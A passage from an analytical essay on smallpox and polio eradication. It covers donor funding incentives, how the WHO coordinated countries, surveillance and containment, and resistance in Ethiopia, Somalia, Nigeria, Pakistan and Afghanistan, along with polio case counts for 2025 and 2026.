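India gained enough from elimination, mostly through avoided infections, to cover its extra cost of $17 million in about six weeks. Donors therefore did not need to pay the government to take part and only had to supply the skills it lacked.

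### Why the money was still short

Barrett concludes that eradication must have been a Nash equilibrium, because the United States would have come out ahead even if it had paid for everything. Yet donors gave little. The United States contributed more than any other country, but the campaign could cover its needs only after others, especially Sweden, contributed too. The WHO team that led the campaign later described the lack of resources as "a serious, continuing problem", and money was barely sufficient even in the final years. Barrett wrote in 2007 that the effort very nearly failed.

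He offers two explanations. The first is that the United States may have held back because it hoped others would contribute and thought that countries sharing the benefits should also share the costs. The second is that the benefits were spread thinly within each country, so nobody had a reason to oppose eradication or much reason to lobby for it.

The first explanation seems too weak to account for much of the shortage. A year's delay cost the United States about $150 million in continued vaccination, more than the whole international bill, so waiting for others was a poor way to save money. The explanation also looks weak in a simple game where two donors each decide, without knowing the other's choice, whether to pay the full bill for something worth 50 times as much to each of them. A donor has reason to hold back only if it thinks the chance that the other will fail to pay is at most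 one in 50. In one equilibrium, each holds back with a probability of one in 50, so both hold back only once in 2,500 times.

Doubts about whether eradication would work may have mattered more, since every earlier campaign had failed. But these doubts should not have stopped a government that was comparing national costs and benefits. Since success would bring the United States benefits worth 50 times the campaign's total cost, it would have gained on average from paying the whole bill if the chance of success was better than 2 per cent.

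More likely, governments were not making this comparison. The American saving of $150 million a year was less than a dollar per person, too little for any group of voters to notice, whereas an official asking for more foreign aid had to find the money in that year's budget. The essay in Global Policy also points to weak domestic pressure. It suggests that strong public opinion could persuade governments to pay for such projects even if no international body can punish those that refuse.

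### Polio's larger bill

The polio campaign had more of this pressure. Rotary International, a worldwide network of service clubs, and several foundations pressed governments to give more, and also contributed money themselves, which reduced the amount governments had to find. Barrett adds that the campaign had learned from smallpox and raised funds more professionally.

Even so, a lack of money forced the polio campaign to cancel or postpone activities in early 2003, for the first time since 1999, and the campaign faced a funding gap of $130 million for 2004 and 2005. As with smallpox, donors did not pay for everything. Barrett reports that even the poorest countries paid between a quarter and a half of the cost of local work.

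The sums were also much larger for polio than for smallpox. The Global Polio Eradication Initiative (GPEI), the partnership that has run the polio campaign since 1988, reported in *Economic Case for Eradicating Polio* that it had spent $9 billion and was seeking another $5.5 billion for 2013 to 2018. Inflation explains only part of the difference.

Polio eradication costs so much that a single donor's self-interest is a much less secure basis for funding than it was for smallpox. According to an American estimate from 1998, the United States would save about $230 million a year if polio vaccination could stop. Discounted at 3 per cent a year, those savings are worth $7.7 billion, or 1.4 times the cost of the 2013 plan, compared with 50 times for smallpox. If the United States had paid for the whole plan itself, it could have expected to profit only if it thought success was more than about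 70 per cent likely. Its savings would not have covered the $14.5 billion that GPEI spent or planned to spend between 1988 and 2018.

In 2004 Barrett thought that polio eradication, like smallpox eradication, was probably a Nash equilibrium, provided that countries could stop vaccinating. The campaign then expected to reach zero cases within about a year. Money already spent doesn't affect whether it is worth continuing, and the remaining cost looked small compared with the future savings. As the end date receded, the remaining cost grew, and the campaign came to depend more on several donors paying together, each of which could hope that the others would pay more.

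The savings were also less certain than they had been for smallpox. GPEI planned for countries to stop using the live oral vaccine by 2019 but to keep using the injected, inactivated one for at least several more years. It estimated that using the inactivated vaccine could cost up to $500 million a year in the 38 countries that received most of its money. A country that keeps vaccinating after eradication still avoids the disease, but it loses much of the savings that were supposed to make paying for eradication worthwhile.

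The Global Polio Eradication Initiative's report compared the cost of eradication in 38 countries from 2013 to 2033 with that of two policies that look cheaper. The totals include treatment and lost earnings as well as vaccination.

| Policy | Children paralysed each year | Total cost over 20 years |
|---|---|---|
| Eradication | None once it succeeds | $10–16 billion |
| Control with reduced campaigns | About 50,000 | $19–23 billion |
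| Routine vaccination only | About 200,000 | $32–38 billion |

These figures come from a report written to persuade donors, and they assume that the plan would work. They still help explain why donors might hesitate. Although eradication was cheaper overall, control was cheaper for donors in the short run, because running it would have cost only about 45 per cent of what the campaign was spending in 2013. Control's high total comes from the costs of illness, which fall mainly on families and economies in the endemic countries.

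Delay reduces the advantage further. The plan cost a little over $900 million a year, and GPEI expected eradication to be worth $6 billion to $10 billion more than control. At that rate of spending, seven to eleven years of delay would use up the difference. This rough estimate ignores discounting and the vaccination costs that would have continued anyway. In 2026, eight years after the plan was due to end, the wild virus was still endemic in two countries.

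A local refusal can also be expensive for donors. Five Nigerian states stopped giving the polio vaccine in 2003 and 2004 amid rumours about its safety, and the virus spread to 19 countries that had been free of polio. GPEI spent more than $220 million responding to outbreaks in 2005 and another $150 million in 2006. If money could have prevented the refusal, donors could have paid a large sum and still saved money. But if donors make such payments, other places may learn to threaten a refusal.

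Donors can make participation attractive with less risk by helping with other diseases at the same time. GPEI estimates that its workers gave as many as 1.3 billion doses of vitamin A between 1988 and 2010, preventing at least 1.1 million deaths. In the Indian state of Bihar, where the polio programme also supported routine immunisation, the share of children with all their basic vaccinations rose from 19 per cent in 2005 to 67 per cent in 2010. The programme was not responsible for all of that increase, since other institutions worked on immunisation too. A government with few polio cases and many deaths from measles has more reason to cooperate with a campaign that helps it fight both.

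## How the smallpox programme brought every endemic country in

Donors could pay for vaccine and vehicles, but an endemic country could still doubt that the others would finish the job, especially in 1967, when some of them were in the middle of civil wars. In the ten-country example above, such doubt was enough to stall a campaign that every government wanted.

When several outcomes are possible and nobody can enforce one, people often settle on the one that stands out, which economists call a focal point. The economist Thomas Schelling described this in 1960. Two friends who have to meet in an unfamiliar town but cannot contact each other may both go to the railway station, since each expects the other to think of it. A focal point only helps people who want to coordinate, so it gives a country that would rather keep the disease no reason to change its mind.

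Countries in the smallpox campaign could form shared expectations around the goal of zero cases, a date for reaching it, or the WHO, which drew up the plan and told each country how the others were doing. The date mattered least because governments never formally agreed to one.

### From a Soviet proposal to a two-vote margin

The WHO's first Director-General, Brock Chisholm, proposed smallpox eradication in 1953, but the World Health Assembly rejected it as unrealistic two years later. *Development of the Global Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1958-1966*, a chapter of the WHO's official history by Fenner and colleagues (1988), describes how Zhdanov of the Soviet Union revived the idea. He argued that other countries could end transmission as his had in 1936, and that countries free of smallpox were spending large sums to protect themselves from those that were not. The Soviet Union was among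 those spending the money, and it had still recorded 537 cases between 1950 and 1957 because travellers kept bringing the disease in from Afghanistan and Iran.

The World Health Assembly voted unanimously for eradication in 1959, but the vote committed the delegates to very little. The Director-General's report put the cost of vaccinating all 977 million people in endemic areas at about $98 million, while the WHO's regular budget for 1960 included $111,081 for smallpox, and no delegate mentioned the gap. Zhdanov's report had suggested a ten-year campaign, and the Soviet draft resolution of 1958 had suggested a much shorter one, but the 1959 resolution contained no deadline. It also did not cover reporting cases or containing outbreaks.

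Many delegates could not have carried out what they voted for, because most came from health ministries, which were often politically weak, while planning departments and other ministries decided how to spend the money. By 1965 a Soviet delegate was complaining that the WHO treated malaria as its favourite daughter and smallpox as its foster child.

Marcolino Candau, the Director-General, doubted that anyone could eradicate smallpox until poor countries had much better basic health services. An expert committee had implied in 1964 that everybody would need vaccinating, but governments had little or no contact with some tribes in the Amazon basin. The assembly still kept demanding faster progress. Candau therefore proposed a separate $2.4 million for smallpox in 1967, on top of the regular budget, to make delegates show whether they had meant their resolutions. They voted in May 1966, and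 a budget needed two-thirds of the votes cast to pass.

| Who proposed the budget | Amount for smallpox | Votes for | Votes needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | About $1 million | 18 | 56 |
| United States | $1.4 million | 36 | 60 |
| Director-General | $2.4 million | 60 | 58 |

No WHO budget had ever passed so narrowly. It would have failed if three of its 60 supporters had voted against it. Neither superpower had argued for the full sum. The Soviet Union, which had complained for years about slow progress, backed the French proposal, and the United States wanted to spend less even though its share of the $2.4 million was only about $800,000. Support came mainly from developing countries and was especially strong in western and central Africa, where the United States had promised help against smallpox and measles.

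Resistance inside the WHO continued after the vote. In July 1966 senior staff cut the Geneva smallpox unit's travel money from $6,400 to $2,400, enough for about three trips. They restored it only after Donald Henderson, the American epidemiologist chosen to lead the unit, proposed to withdraw. In August Candau spoke publicly of a ten-year programme, as President Lyndon Johnson had the year before. But the WHO later told its staff to leave the date out of official documents because it was unsure of success, so the deadline can't have done much to steady anyone's expectations.

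### How two rivals came to work together

The United States and the Soviet Union each had self-interested reasons to join the programme. CSIS's *Smallpox Eradication*, a case study from a Washington research institute, describes the Soviet proposal as a way to mark the country's return to the WHO, challenge American influence there and advertise Soviet success against disease. American officials at first saw smallpox as a Soviet project that would compete with the malaria campaign they favoured. By 1965 malaria eradication was in trouble, and President Johnson wanted an international initiative that would improve the country's image during the Vietnam War.

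The American programme also grew partly by accident. It began in 1961 as a field trial of a new measles vaccine in western Africa. The Communicable Disease Center (CDC), the American public-health agency, turned a planned measles campaign into a much larger one against measles and smallpox, which eventually covered 20 countries. Both superpowers wanted influence in newly independent countries, and a shared health programme let them compete for it without obstructing each other.

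Soviet and American contributions complemented each other. The Soviet Union sent epidemiologists and, between 1958 and 1979, provided 1.4 billion doses of vaccine, most of what the campaign used. The United States sent more than 100 technical staff and trained people for the African programme. Henderson ran the WHO's smallpox unit while remaining on the CDC's payroll. The unit sent specimens from suspected patients alternately to laboratories in Atlanta and Moscow to avoid overloading either, which also meant that neither rival had sole control over the diagnosis. The two laboratories later became the only authorised stores of the virus, as the Arms Control Association's *The Smallpox Destruction Debate* recounts.

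Soviet leaders objected to having an American in charge, though they later told Henderson that they had checked his background and trusted him. When some Soviet vaccine turned out to be ineffective, he raised the problem privately with his Soviet counterparts and they resolved it. An earlier rule probably made this easier. When the WHO's Executive Board accepted the first Soviet gift of vaccine in 1958, it required all donated vaccine to be of acceptable quality. After 1967 the smallpox staff applied that standard to every vaccine in the programmes they supported, so they could question a Soviet batch without singling out the Soviet Union.

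CSIS attributes much of the cooperation to health experts' freedom from politics. That seems right for the work between Geneva, Atlanta and Moscow, but the American and Soviet governments had tried to keep the budget small, and American officials later delayed the programme in Ethiopia for years.

### A plan without powers

The WHO could only persuade governments to take part, and it had few staff to do so. According to *The Intensified Smallpox Eradication Programme, 1967-1980*, another chapter of the official history, the WHO's smallpox programme never had more than 150 professional staff in any year, including consultants. They guided work that at times involved 150,000 people in more than 50 countries. The Geneva unit had only ten people for most of the campaign, four of them secretaries.

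CSIS calls the WHO a "critical focal point", mostly meaning a place where governments could meet. The WHO was also a focal point in Schelling's sense, because it helped each country form expectations about the others. Every two or three weeks, its Geneva unit published an account of the campaign's progress and problems. The unit also brought together programme managers from neighbouring countries and asked each government to name one person, rather than an office, as responsible for smallpox. When lower-level officials did nothing, WHO staff sometimes went directly to heads of state.

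The campaign started without every country in it. China, North Korea, East Germany and North Vietnam had no direct representation in the WHO in 1966. All four were thought to be free of endemic smallpox, but nobody could confirm it. South Africa, Mozambique and Southern Rhodesia did have the disease in 1967, and until the 1970s the WHO found it difficult or impossible to communicate with them about it. It did not have adequate contact with every country until 1979. Governments joined over more than a decade, often after their neighbours had succeeded. If all of them had been required to join before anyone began, the campaign would probably never have started.

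### Counting cases instead of vaccinations

Until 1967 most countries measured progress by the number of people they had vaccinated, from which they could learn little about how much smallpox remained. In the early 1960s several governments reported vaccinating at least half their people every year and still had many cases, because the vaccine was poor and nobody checked the work. The planners of the intensified programme instead judged each country by whether it still had smallpox. They also kept a coverage target of 80 per cent, which they chose because a well-run campaign could reach it, not for epidemiological reasons.

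Henderson (1987), in *Principles and lessons from the smallpox eradication programme*, ranks measurable objectives, and regular evaluation against them, among the campaign's most important lessons. Zero cases was a particularly useful objective because it meant the same thing everywhere, whereas a government could argue about whether 75 per cent vaccination coverage was good enough for its circumstances.

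To know whether it had reached zero, a country had to look for cases. Under the 1966 plan, every hospital and dispensary was to report each week whether it had seen any suspected smallpox. If a report did not arrive, someone would contact the facility. This prevented officials from mistaking a missing report for an absence of disease. That risk was serious, since countries had been reporting only about one case in a hundred, by the Center for Global Development's estimate.

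When a case turned up, a team traced where the patient had caught the disease and whom the patient might have infected. It then isolated the patient and vaccinated the people nearby. Epidemiologists call the search for cases "surveillance" and the response to each outbreak "containment". Alexander Langmuir of the CDC had developed this form of surveillance in the United States, and Henderson, who had worked with him for a decade, brought it to the WHO.

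Containment worked because smallpox spread slowly and only from people with a rash, mostly to those in close contact with them. Ten to fourteen days passed between one generation of cases and the next. If each patient infects five others and a generation takes two weeks, a team that arrives two weeks after the first rash finds about five new patients, while a team that arrives after six weeks finds about 125. From 1974 the programme therefore aimed to discover three-quarters of outbreaks within two weeks of the first case and to begin containment within 48 hours of discovery. It also set a standard that no new cases should appear more than 17 days after containment began. People could take up to 17 days to fall ill after infection, so a later case suggested that somebody had caught smallpox after the team arrived.

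Outsiders could check much of this. Searchers showed villagers a card with a photograph of a patient and asked whether they had seen anyone like that. Successful vaccination left a scar, so separate teams could check coverage without relying on the vaccinators' records. Survivors often had pockmarks for life, which let investigators find evidence of past cases. *Ethiopia, Yemen and Democratic Yemen*, also from the official history, reports a search in Yemen in 1978 and 1979, where case reporting had been very poor. The teams examined 116,184 people and found 2,514 with smallpox scars on their faces. None was under 11 and none had caught the disease after 1969, which was strong evidence that Yemen had been free of smallpox for about nine years.

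Countries that had spent decades protecting themselves were unlikely to stop vaccinating just because another government said it was free of smallpox. The WHO therefore required at least two years of active searching after a country's last known case, then sent an international commission to examine the evidence. A global commission of scientists and administrators reviewed the evidence for the whole world before the World Health Assembly declared eradication in 1980. *Lessons and Benefits*, the official history's closing assessment, argues that certification would have convinced few people without an international agency able to recruit respected scientists from many countries.

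### India and the use of force

In September 1973, smallpox was still endemic in only five countries: India, Bangladesh, Nepal, Pakistan and Ethiopia. India's government already wanted to eliminate the disease, but its health service had to give up a method it knew well. Mahendra Dutta, an Indian health official, called in favours and threatened to resign so that the service would adopt surveillance and containment, according to India Currents' *The Smallpox Story*. Tens of thousands of workers then searched villages, markets and houses across the Asian countries that still had smallpox. Pakistan recorded no transmission after 1974, and India, Bangladesh and Nepal stopped it in 1975.

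Accounts of this success often centre on a few people in Geneva. Bhattacharya (2007), in *Struggling to a monumental triumph*, argues that it depended on a much wider group, including Indian and international field officials. His objection is relevant to the official history, which Henderson and his successor at the smallpox unit, Isao Arita, helped to write.

Between 1973 and 1975, American epidemiologists working for the WHO in South Asia intimidated local health officials and used coercion to contain smallpox outbreaks. Nepali Times' *How Nepal eradicated the smallpox virus* cites a 1975 case from Bihar, documented by the historian Paul Greenough, in which police accompanied health officials to a tribal family's home to carry out a vaccination. According to the same article, coerced vaccinations were not common in South Asia or elsewhere.

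The new method probably made force more tempting. A mass campaign could miss a fifth of the population and still meet its target, but a containment team had to vaccinate everyone around a patient within days, and one household that refused could keep the outbreak going.

People had reasons to refuse vaccination. California Healthline's *Bodies Remember* describes how India's violent and coercive family-planning campaign left communities suspicious of vaccinators. Vaccinators also often came when working people could not see them, and the programme did too little to explain the benefits of vaccination. Better explanations and evening visits might have removed some of the resistance that vaccinators answered with threats.

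Coercion helped to contain outbreaks in the short run, but it angered the public and local health workers and may have made people more hostile to later vaccination campaigns. It is hard to say whether India could have reached zero cases without it. The searches covered the entire country, while documented cases of force were fairly rare, so without force the campaign would most likely have taken longer rather than failed, though the delay would have meant more deaths.

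### Ethiopia's three-year refusal

Ethiopia was the last country with endemic smallpox to join the programme, and for nearly three years its government would not let WHO smallpox staff visit. The country already had a malaria programme with 8,000 workers and a budget of more than $8 million a year, mostly from foreign donors. The malaria programme's American adviser and his Ethiopian counterpart had persuaded the health minister that a smallpox campaign would ruin it, and advised him to refuse even exploratory talks.

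WHO staff tried to bypass them by going through officials in Geneva and Washington. They also briefed George Lythcott, a senior adviser to the American smallpox programme in Africa, who was due to speak at a conference in Addis Ababa and could talk to Ethiopian officials there. American officials cancelled his trip without explanation. Some American officials were thus helping to keep the campaign out of Ethiopia while the United States was helping to eliminate smallpox in western Africa.

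In October 1969 the WHO asked again, and this time a subordinate sent a favourable reply while the minister was abroad. Henderson and a colleague flew in at once. The minister was displeased to find them there when he returned, but he gave them two weeks to write a plan. The programme began in 1971 and recorded about 26,000 cases that year, in a country that had been reporting a few hundred.

Even then the government gave it little support. Ethiopia had only a mild form of smallpox, variola minor, which ranked low among its many health problems. For the first four years fewer than 100 people worked on the campaign, mostly travelling on foot and by mule. More than half the population lived over a day's walk from any road. In the central highlands many people preferred variolation to vaccination. Variolation was the old practice of infecting a healthy person with material from a patient's sores.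 It usually caused a milder illness, but it could start new outbreaks. Elsewhere people were so eager for vaccination that villages reported false outbreaks to attract a team.

Ethiopia was able to eliminate smallpox because the revolutionary government that took power in 1974 gave the campaign much more support, and because success in Asia freed experienced staff and equipment. Local volunteers and helicopters reached areas that the mule teams had struggled to cover. The last known patient, in August 1976, had caught smallpox through variolation. The campaign took less than six years, after a few officials protecting another health programme had delayed its start by almost three years.

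### Concealed cases in Somalia

The WHO was preparing to announce that the world might be free of smallpox when, seven weeks after Ethiopia's last case, the Atlanta laboratory found poxvirus in two specimens from Somalia.

Its staff had doubted Somalia's reports for some time. *Somalia and Djibouti*, another part of the official history, explains why. Between October 1972 and February 1976 the government reported 38 imported cases and said the disease had spread from them only once. No other country had done so well, yet Somalia had few staff and no organised system for finding cases. Of the 30 cases with dates, officials claimed to have detected 20 within three days of the rash appearing, when even experienced doctors had trouble recognising smallpox. Some reports also reached Geneva through a foreign embassy before the government sent them.

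The outbreak was far larger than the government admitted. Smallpox patients in Mogadishu went to two parts of the same hospital, one that reported its cases and one that did not. The official count for 1976 was 34, but a second register, which outsiders did not see until 1978, listed more than 500. The WHO's adviser in Somalia had known that the disease was established there, so having an international official in the country did not guarantee that WHO headquarters would learn of it.

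Somali officials had spent years criticising Ethiopia's campaign, and the two countries were moving towards war. The officials hoped to contain the outbreak quietly and avoid the stigma of Somalia being the last infected country. The goal of zero cases had helped bring governments into the programme, but as more countries reached it, those still infected had more reason to hide their cases.

Somali officials apparently sent specimens because hiding cases had become riskier. Smallpox had appeared in the capital, and a letter from Henderson warned that eradication would soon be announced. A WHO adviser from the Ethiopian programme, detained by Somali police after he crossed the border, also convinced officials that Ethiopia's campaign was better than they had believed. The embarrassment would be much greater if smallpox was found in Somalia after the world had declared it eradicated.

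The government still kept WHO epidemiologists away from patients' homes and most of the country. In December Ivan Ladnyi, a Soviet doctor and Assistant Director-General of the WHO, visited Mogadishu and gained access to the hospital and the city. Transmission there soon subsided. But the health minister demanded at least $2 million before he would allow a national search. The WHO thought this exorbitant and offered $350,000. Somalia agreed in January 1977, after the Director-General met privately with the Somali member of the WHO's Executive Board. The search began in March and found smallpox throughout the south.

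In May 1977 the Somali government declared an emergency and gave the campaign its full support. Experienced epidemiologists arrived from other programmes, and people could claim a reward of about $32 for reporting a case. Somalia recorded more than 3,000 cases that year, the last on 26 October. The WHO spent over $6 million there between 1977 and 1979, including on two years of searching after the last case. The earlier months of concealment and bargaining appear to have added to that cost.

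### How much of it was luck

According to the official history, success was never certain, even in the last years. In February 1976, when smallpox was known to survive only in Ethiopia, Henderson warned that the WHO had no money for the programme there beyond April or May. If the money had run out, the disease could have spread back into countries that had just eliminated it.

Chance also helped elsewhere. Yemen's last known cases occurred just before its vaccination campaign began, apparently because a severe epidemic between 1957 and 1963, together with variolation, had left most people immune. This was fortunate, because planners had expected Yemen to be among the hardest countries, and the campaign soon deteriorated. Ethiopia's last outbreak ended in August 1976, less than a year before the Somali army occupied the region where it had occurred. If Ethiopia had refused to join for another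 year, its final searches might have taken place in a war zone.

Still, many of these accidents affected when the campaign would succeed more than whether it could. If the 1966 budget had failed, the assembly would have had to vote again, probably on a smaller sum. The programme also recovered from serious bad luck. In 1972 smallpox returned to Bangladesh and Botswana, and the WHO confirmed that it had also returned to Iran and Iraq. Special campaigns cleared it from Botswana, Iran and Iraq by late 1973, and Bangladesh was free of it in 1975. Even during the Somali occupation, an Ethiopian delegation met Somali health officials in Nairobi in September 1977 to exchange information on smallpox.

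The campaign could absorb such setbacks only while donors and governments kept it going, and they nearly let it lapse. Zhdanov had picked smallpox partly because he thought it would be the easiest disease to eradicate, and its properties helped most in the countries that cooperated least. Somalia could keep a second hospital register, but only people with symptoms spread smallpox, so once searchers could travel freely, they could trace the outbreak from one visible case to the next.

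## Why polio survives in the last countries

Polio workers cannot trace an outbreak this way, because most people who spread the virus never look ill. *Towards the endgame and beyond* (Klepac, Metcalf and colleagues, 2013) puts the share of infections that lead to permanent paralysis at one in 200. So when doctors find one paralysed child, on average about 200 people have caught the virus, nearly all without knowing it.

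The campaign therefore has to vaccinate almost every young child across a large area several times. It needs the consent of far more people than the smallpox programme did, and in the last countries some of them have refused.

### Silent infections and repeated doses

The virus can circulate for a long time before it paralyses anyone. If each infection has a one in 200 chance of causing paralysis, 100 infections will leave nobody paralysed 61 per cent of the time, and 500 will do so 8 per cent of the time. Karachi, Pakistan's largest city, had no recorded cases between December 2024 and October 2026, when a six-month-old boy fell ill, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 7th polio case of 2026* (2026). The virus was there the whole time, and officials knew this only because they test sewage for it. In 2025 they found it in 608 samples across Pakistan, which recorded 31 cases that year,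 according to the WHO's *Statement of the forty fourth meeting of the Polio IHR Emergency Committee* (2026).

Isolating a paralysed child and vaccinating only the neighbours would miss most of the people spreading polio, so Pakistan tries to vaccinate all its children under five, more than 45 million of them, several times a year. This takes more than 400,000 workers, according to *WHO sees ‘historic opportunity’ to end polio in Pakistan* (Ahmed, 2026). That is more than twice as many as the whole smallpox programme had at its busiest.

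The repetition is necessary because a child usually needs several doses to become immune, and the oral vaccine works less well where other gut infections are common. Suppose each dose protects half of the children who are not yet immune. Five rounds that reach every child then make 97 per cent immune, just enough to stop transmission where R0 is 30. If vaccinators miss a different 5 per cent of children each time, a sixth round makes up for it. But if they miss the same 5 per cent every time, vaccination can't protect more than 95 per cent, however many rounds they hold. (Some of the missed children will become immune by catching the virus, which the campaign is trying to prevent.) A small community that always refuses can therefore do more damage than vaccinators who carelessly miss a larger number of children, but different ones each round.

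Repeated rounds can also create the refusals that make them fail, as happened in Nigeria.

### The boycott in northern Nigeria

In the early 2000s about half of the world's polio cases were in Nigeria, and the WHO responded by sending vaccinators more often, with five national immunisation days in 2001, eight in 2002 and eleven in 2003. In the north, people increasingly turned the teams away, sometimes violently. In *The Last Mile*, a critical essay on the polio campaign, Magone (2014) explains that people there were suspicious of strangers so determined to enter their homes over polio while the government and its foreign partners neglected measles and malaria.

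In July 2003 the Supreme Council for Sharia, an Islamic body in northern Nigeria, called for vaccination to stop until the vaccine was confirmed harmless. Some people feared it contained substances that would make them sterile.

Magone reproduces a conversation from that year that makes it hard to blame ignorance, as many accounts did at the time. The Emir of Kazaure, a political and religious leader in Jigawa state, told a WHO representative that when he and others raised the fear of sterility in 2000 and 2001, they asked for evidence and received assurances. He also asked why the vaccinators kept returning to the same children if the vaccine worked, and how much the campaign had spent in Nigeria to get rid of 109 cases when so many children were dying of measles, malaria and diarrhoea.

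The repeated visits he asked about were needed because one dose is often not enough. His question about money was harder to answer, because it raised Barrett's last-country problem on the scale of a single state. Other countries would get much of the benefit of eliminating polio in Jigawa, while people there would have gained more from help with measles.

Ending the boycott took months of negotiation. In March 2004 a committee of Nigerian and foreign scientists and religious leaders tested the vaccine and found it harmless, and the campaign switched to vaccine from Indonesia, a mostly Muslim country. Outbreaks caused by the boycott reached 19 other countries.

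Nigeria had vaccine, vaccinators and the national government's support, but state and religious leaders opposed the campaign and had enough local authority to stop it. They were persuaded by evidence they had helped to produce and a supplier they trusted. Both cost little compared with the outbreaks, and the WHO could have offered them two years earlier.

The later campaign was less conciliatory. Magone describes home searches, threats to imprison parents who refused vaccination, and the arrest of journalists who had criticised it on the radio. Nigeria was still one of three countries where polio was endemic in 2013, but it has since eliminated the wild virus. It is hard to say how much the coercion contributed, or whether patience would have eliminated the virus sooner.

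### Killings and a false vaccination drive in Pakistan

Pakistan's national government has worked hard to eliminate polio. In November 2026, after the year's ninth case, Prime Minister Shehbaz Sharif sent health officials to all four provinces and gave them a week to draw up a joint plan (The Express Tribune, *Pakistan reports 9th polio case this year*, 2026). But the government cannot protect its vaccinators everywhere. Early in 2026, the WHO estimated that vaccinators were missing more than 250,000 children in the south of Khyber Pakhtunkhwa, a province on the Afghan border, mainly because of insecurity.

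By Magone's count, attackers murdered twenty vaccinators in Pakistan and at least ten in Nigeria between December 2012 and June 2013. The world recorded 55 polio cases in those months, so about one vaccinator was killed for every two cases. Police escorts did not solve the problem because attackers killed them too, and Pakistan eventually allowed vaccinators to carry weapons. The Express Tribune has also reported an attack on a polio team in Mohmand, another border district, that killed two policemen.

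Some of the hostility to vaccinators came from a 2011 operation by the American Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). The agency used a hepatitis B vaccination drive in the town of Abbottabad as cover while it tried to confirm that Osama bin Laden was living there. Newspapers exposed the ruse that July, and the Taliban used it to argue that vaccinators could not be trusted.

The economists Monica Martinez-Bravo and Andreas Stegmann measured the effect in *In Vaccines We Trust?* (2022). They compared children born before and after the exposure, in districts with more and less support for Islamist parties. They assumed that Taliban propaganda would persuade more parents where that support was strong. Vaccination rates fell by 12 to 20 per cent for each standard deviation of extra support (roughly how far a typical district is from the average). This method cannot separate the effect of the ruse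 from the effect of the propaganda about it. It would also miss any loss of trust that was the same in every district, so the total damage may have been larger.

The study covers vaccination rates, not violence, and it is much harder to tell how much the ruse contributed to the killings. Armed groups fighting the government had their own reasons to attack a programme it cared about, although the ruse did make their accusation partly true.

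Magone also objects to how the campaign divided the danger between local and international staff. Its 2013 plan was to stay in insecure areas and rely more on local staff than on international ones. She suspects that the deaths of 30 foreigners in six months would have put the programme in doubt, whereas it kept expanding after the deaths of 30 local workers. This seems plausible, but she overstates the contrast with smallpox. She says international staff finished off smallpox in South Asia, but local workers did most of the searching there too.

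Pakistan has two different problems. In the border districts, the obstacle is mostly armed groups that the government does not control. In Karachi, it is closer to a lack of means to manage and check a very large workforce. Vaccinators there reported high coverage in recent campaigns, but the virus persisted. An audit found that they were missing more children than their data indicated, and the WHO's advisers think the gap is large enough to explain the continued transmission. Unlike smallpox vaccination, polio drops leave no scar, so inspectors cannot check vaccinators' records as easily.

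### Afghanistan's restrictions on house-to-house vaccination

Afghanistan used to have the same problem as Pakistan's border districts. While the Taliban were fighting the previous government, vaccinators could not reach many Taliban-held areas. Access improved once the Taliban became the government in August 2021. That November, they supported the first nationwide campaign in more than three years. It was meant to include 3.3 million children in remote areas that the programme had never reached, according to La Prensa Latina's *Afghanistan to resume polio campaign in November with Taliban support*.

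Since October 2024, however, no vaccinators have gone from house to house. The WHO attributes this to "security concerns" without saying whose. Amu TV and Zarin TV (2026) attribute it to the Taliban, and Zarin TV adds that the government moved vaccination to mosques. In these "site-to-site" campaigns, families must bring their children to the vaccinators. The WHO's committee worries that these campaigns often miss children, particularly the youngest, and that very few women work as vaccinators. In Pakistan about 60 per cent of polio workers are women, who can enter homes where families would not admit a man they don't know.

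Of the three cases, Afghanistan comes closest to an unwilling country. It still takes part in eradication, and in 2025 it held two national and five regional campaigns, as well as others that used injected vaccine in high-risk areas. But it refuses house-to-house vaccination, the method that works best. A vaccinator who visits every house learns who lives there, and a government that came to power through an insurgency may care more about that than about some extra coverage. The government can want polio gone and still put its own security first, and donors cannot change that by paying for more vaccine.

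### The counts for 2026

At the end of 2025, Afghanistan had recorded nine polio cases for the year, but by March 2026 the count for 2025 had risen to 21 (WHO, 2026). Afghanistan sends its samples to a laboratory in Islamabad, and a large backlog of untested samples built up after Pakistan and Afghanistan closed their land border in October 2025. Somali officials had deliberately hidden smallpox cases, but here a dispute between two countries was enough to make the epidemic look less than half its real size.

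In July 2026 a delegation from the WHO and the polio campaign's oversight board visited Pakistan and Afghanistan. The delegation told Pakistan that it had a "historic opportunity" and that the next six to twelve months would be critical. Ahmed reported that Pakistan had recorded three cases so far that year and Afghanistan seven. By early November Afghanistan had recorded 50, according to The Express Tribune. Pakistan reached ten later that month, according to Xinhua's *Pakistan reports 10th polio case of 2026* (2026).

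| Recorded wild polio cases | All of 2025 | 2026, to late July | 2026, latest count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan | 21 | 7 | 50 (early November) |
| Pakistan | 31 | 3 | 10 (late November) |
| Both | 52 | 10 | 60 |

*Afghanistan and Pakistan Record 60 Polio Cases in 2026* (Rahmati, 2026) confirms a combined total of at least 60 cases by early December. That is more than in 2025 but well below the 99 cases of 2024. The July figures made progress look better than it was, partly because polio spreads least between December and May, so most of a year's cases come later. The comparison with 2025 doesn't have this problem. It shows that cases have fallen by about two-thirds in Pakistan and more than doubled in Afghanistan.

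Afghan and Pakistani officials each trace polio cases to the other country. Afghan health authorities blame the mass return of refugees from Pakistan. Xinhua's *6 new polio cases confirmed in E. Afghanistan amid returnee influx* (2026) reports that the head of public health in the eastern province of Nangarhar gave this as the main reason for a cluster of new cases in August. Pakistani officials cite genetic evidence that the virus in all three of the year's cases from Khyber, a border district, is related to strains circulating in Afghanistan. Zarin TV cites experts who put much of the blame on the end of door-to-door vaccination.

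These explanations are compatible. Returning families may bring the virus or arrive with unvaccinated children, and the WHO's committee had warned in January that they would make the programme's work harder. But an imported virus spreads only where enough children are unprotected, and site-to-site campaigns leave more of them unprotected. However, transmission in eastern Afghanistan had fallen considerably in 2025 under the same restrictions, so the restrictions alone don't explain why cases rose there in 2026. Most likely, the restrictions left a growing number of young children unprotected, and the movement of people helped determine when and where the virus reached them. Pakistan is unlikely to be the source of the whole increase, because its own cases were falling.

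Polio also spreads within Pakistan, so not every case there can be blamed on Afghanistan. The virus in Pakistan's tenth case, for example, was related to a strain already circulating in southern Khyber Pakhtunkhwa. The WHO treats the two countries as a single epidemiological block because the same chains of infection run through both.

### What the WHO can do about a laggard

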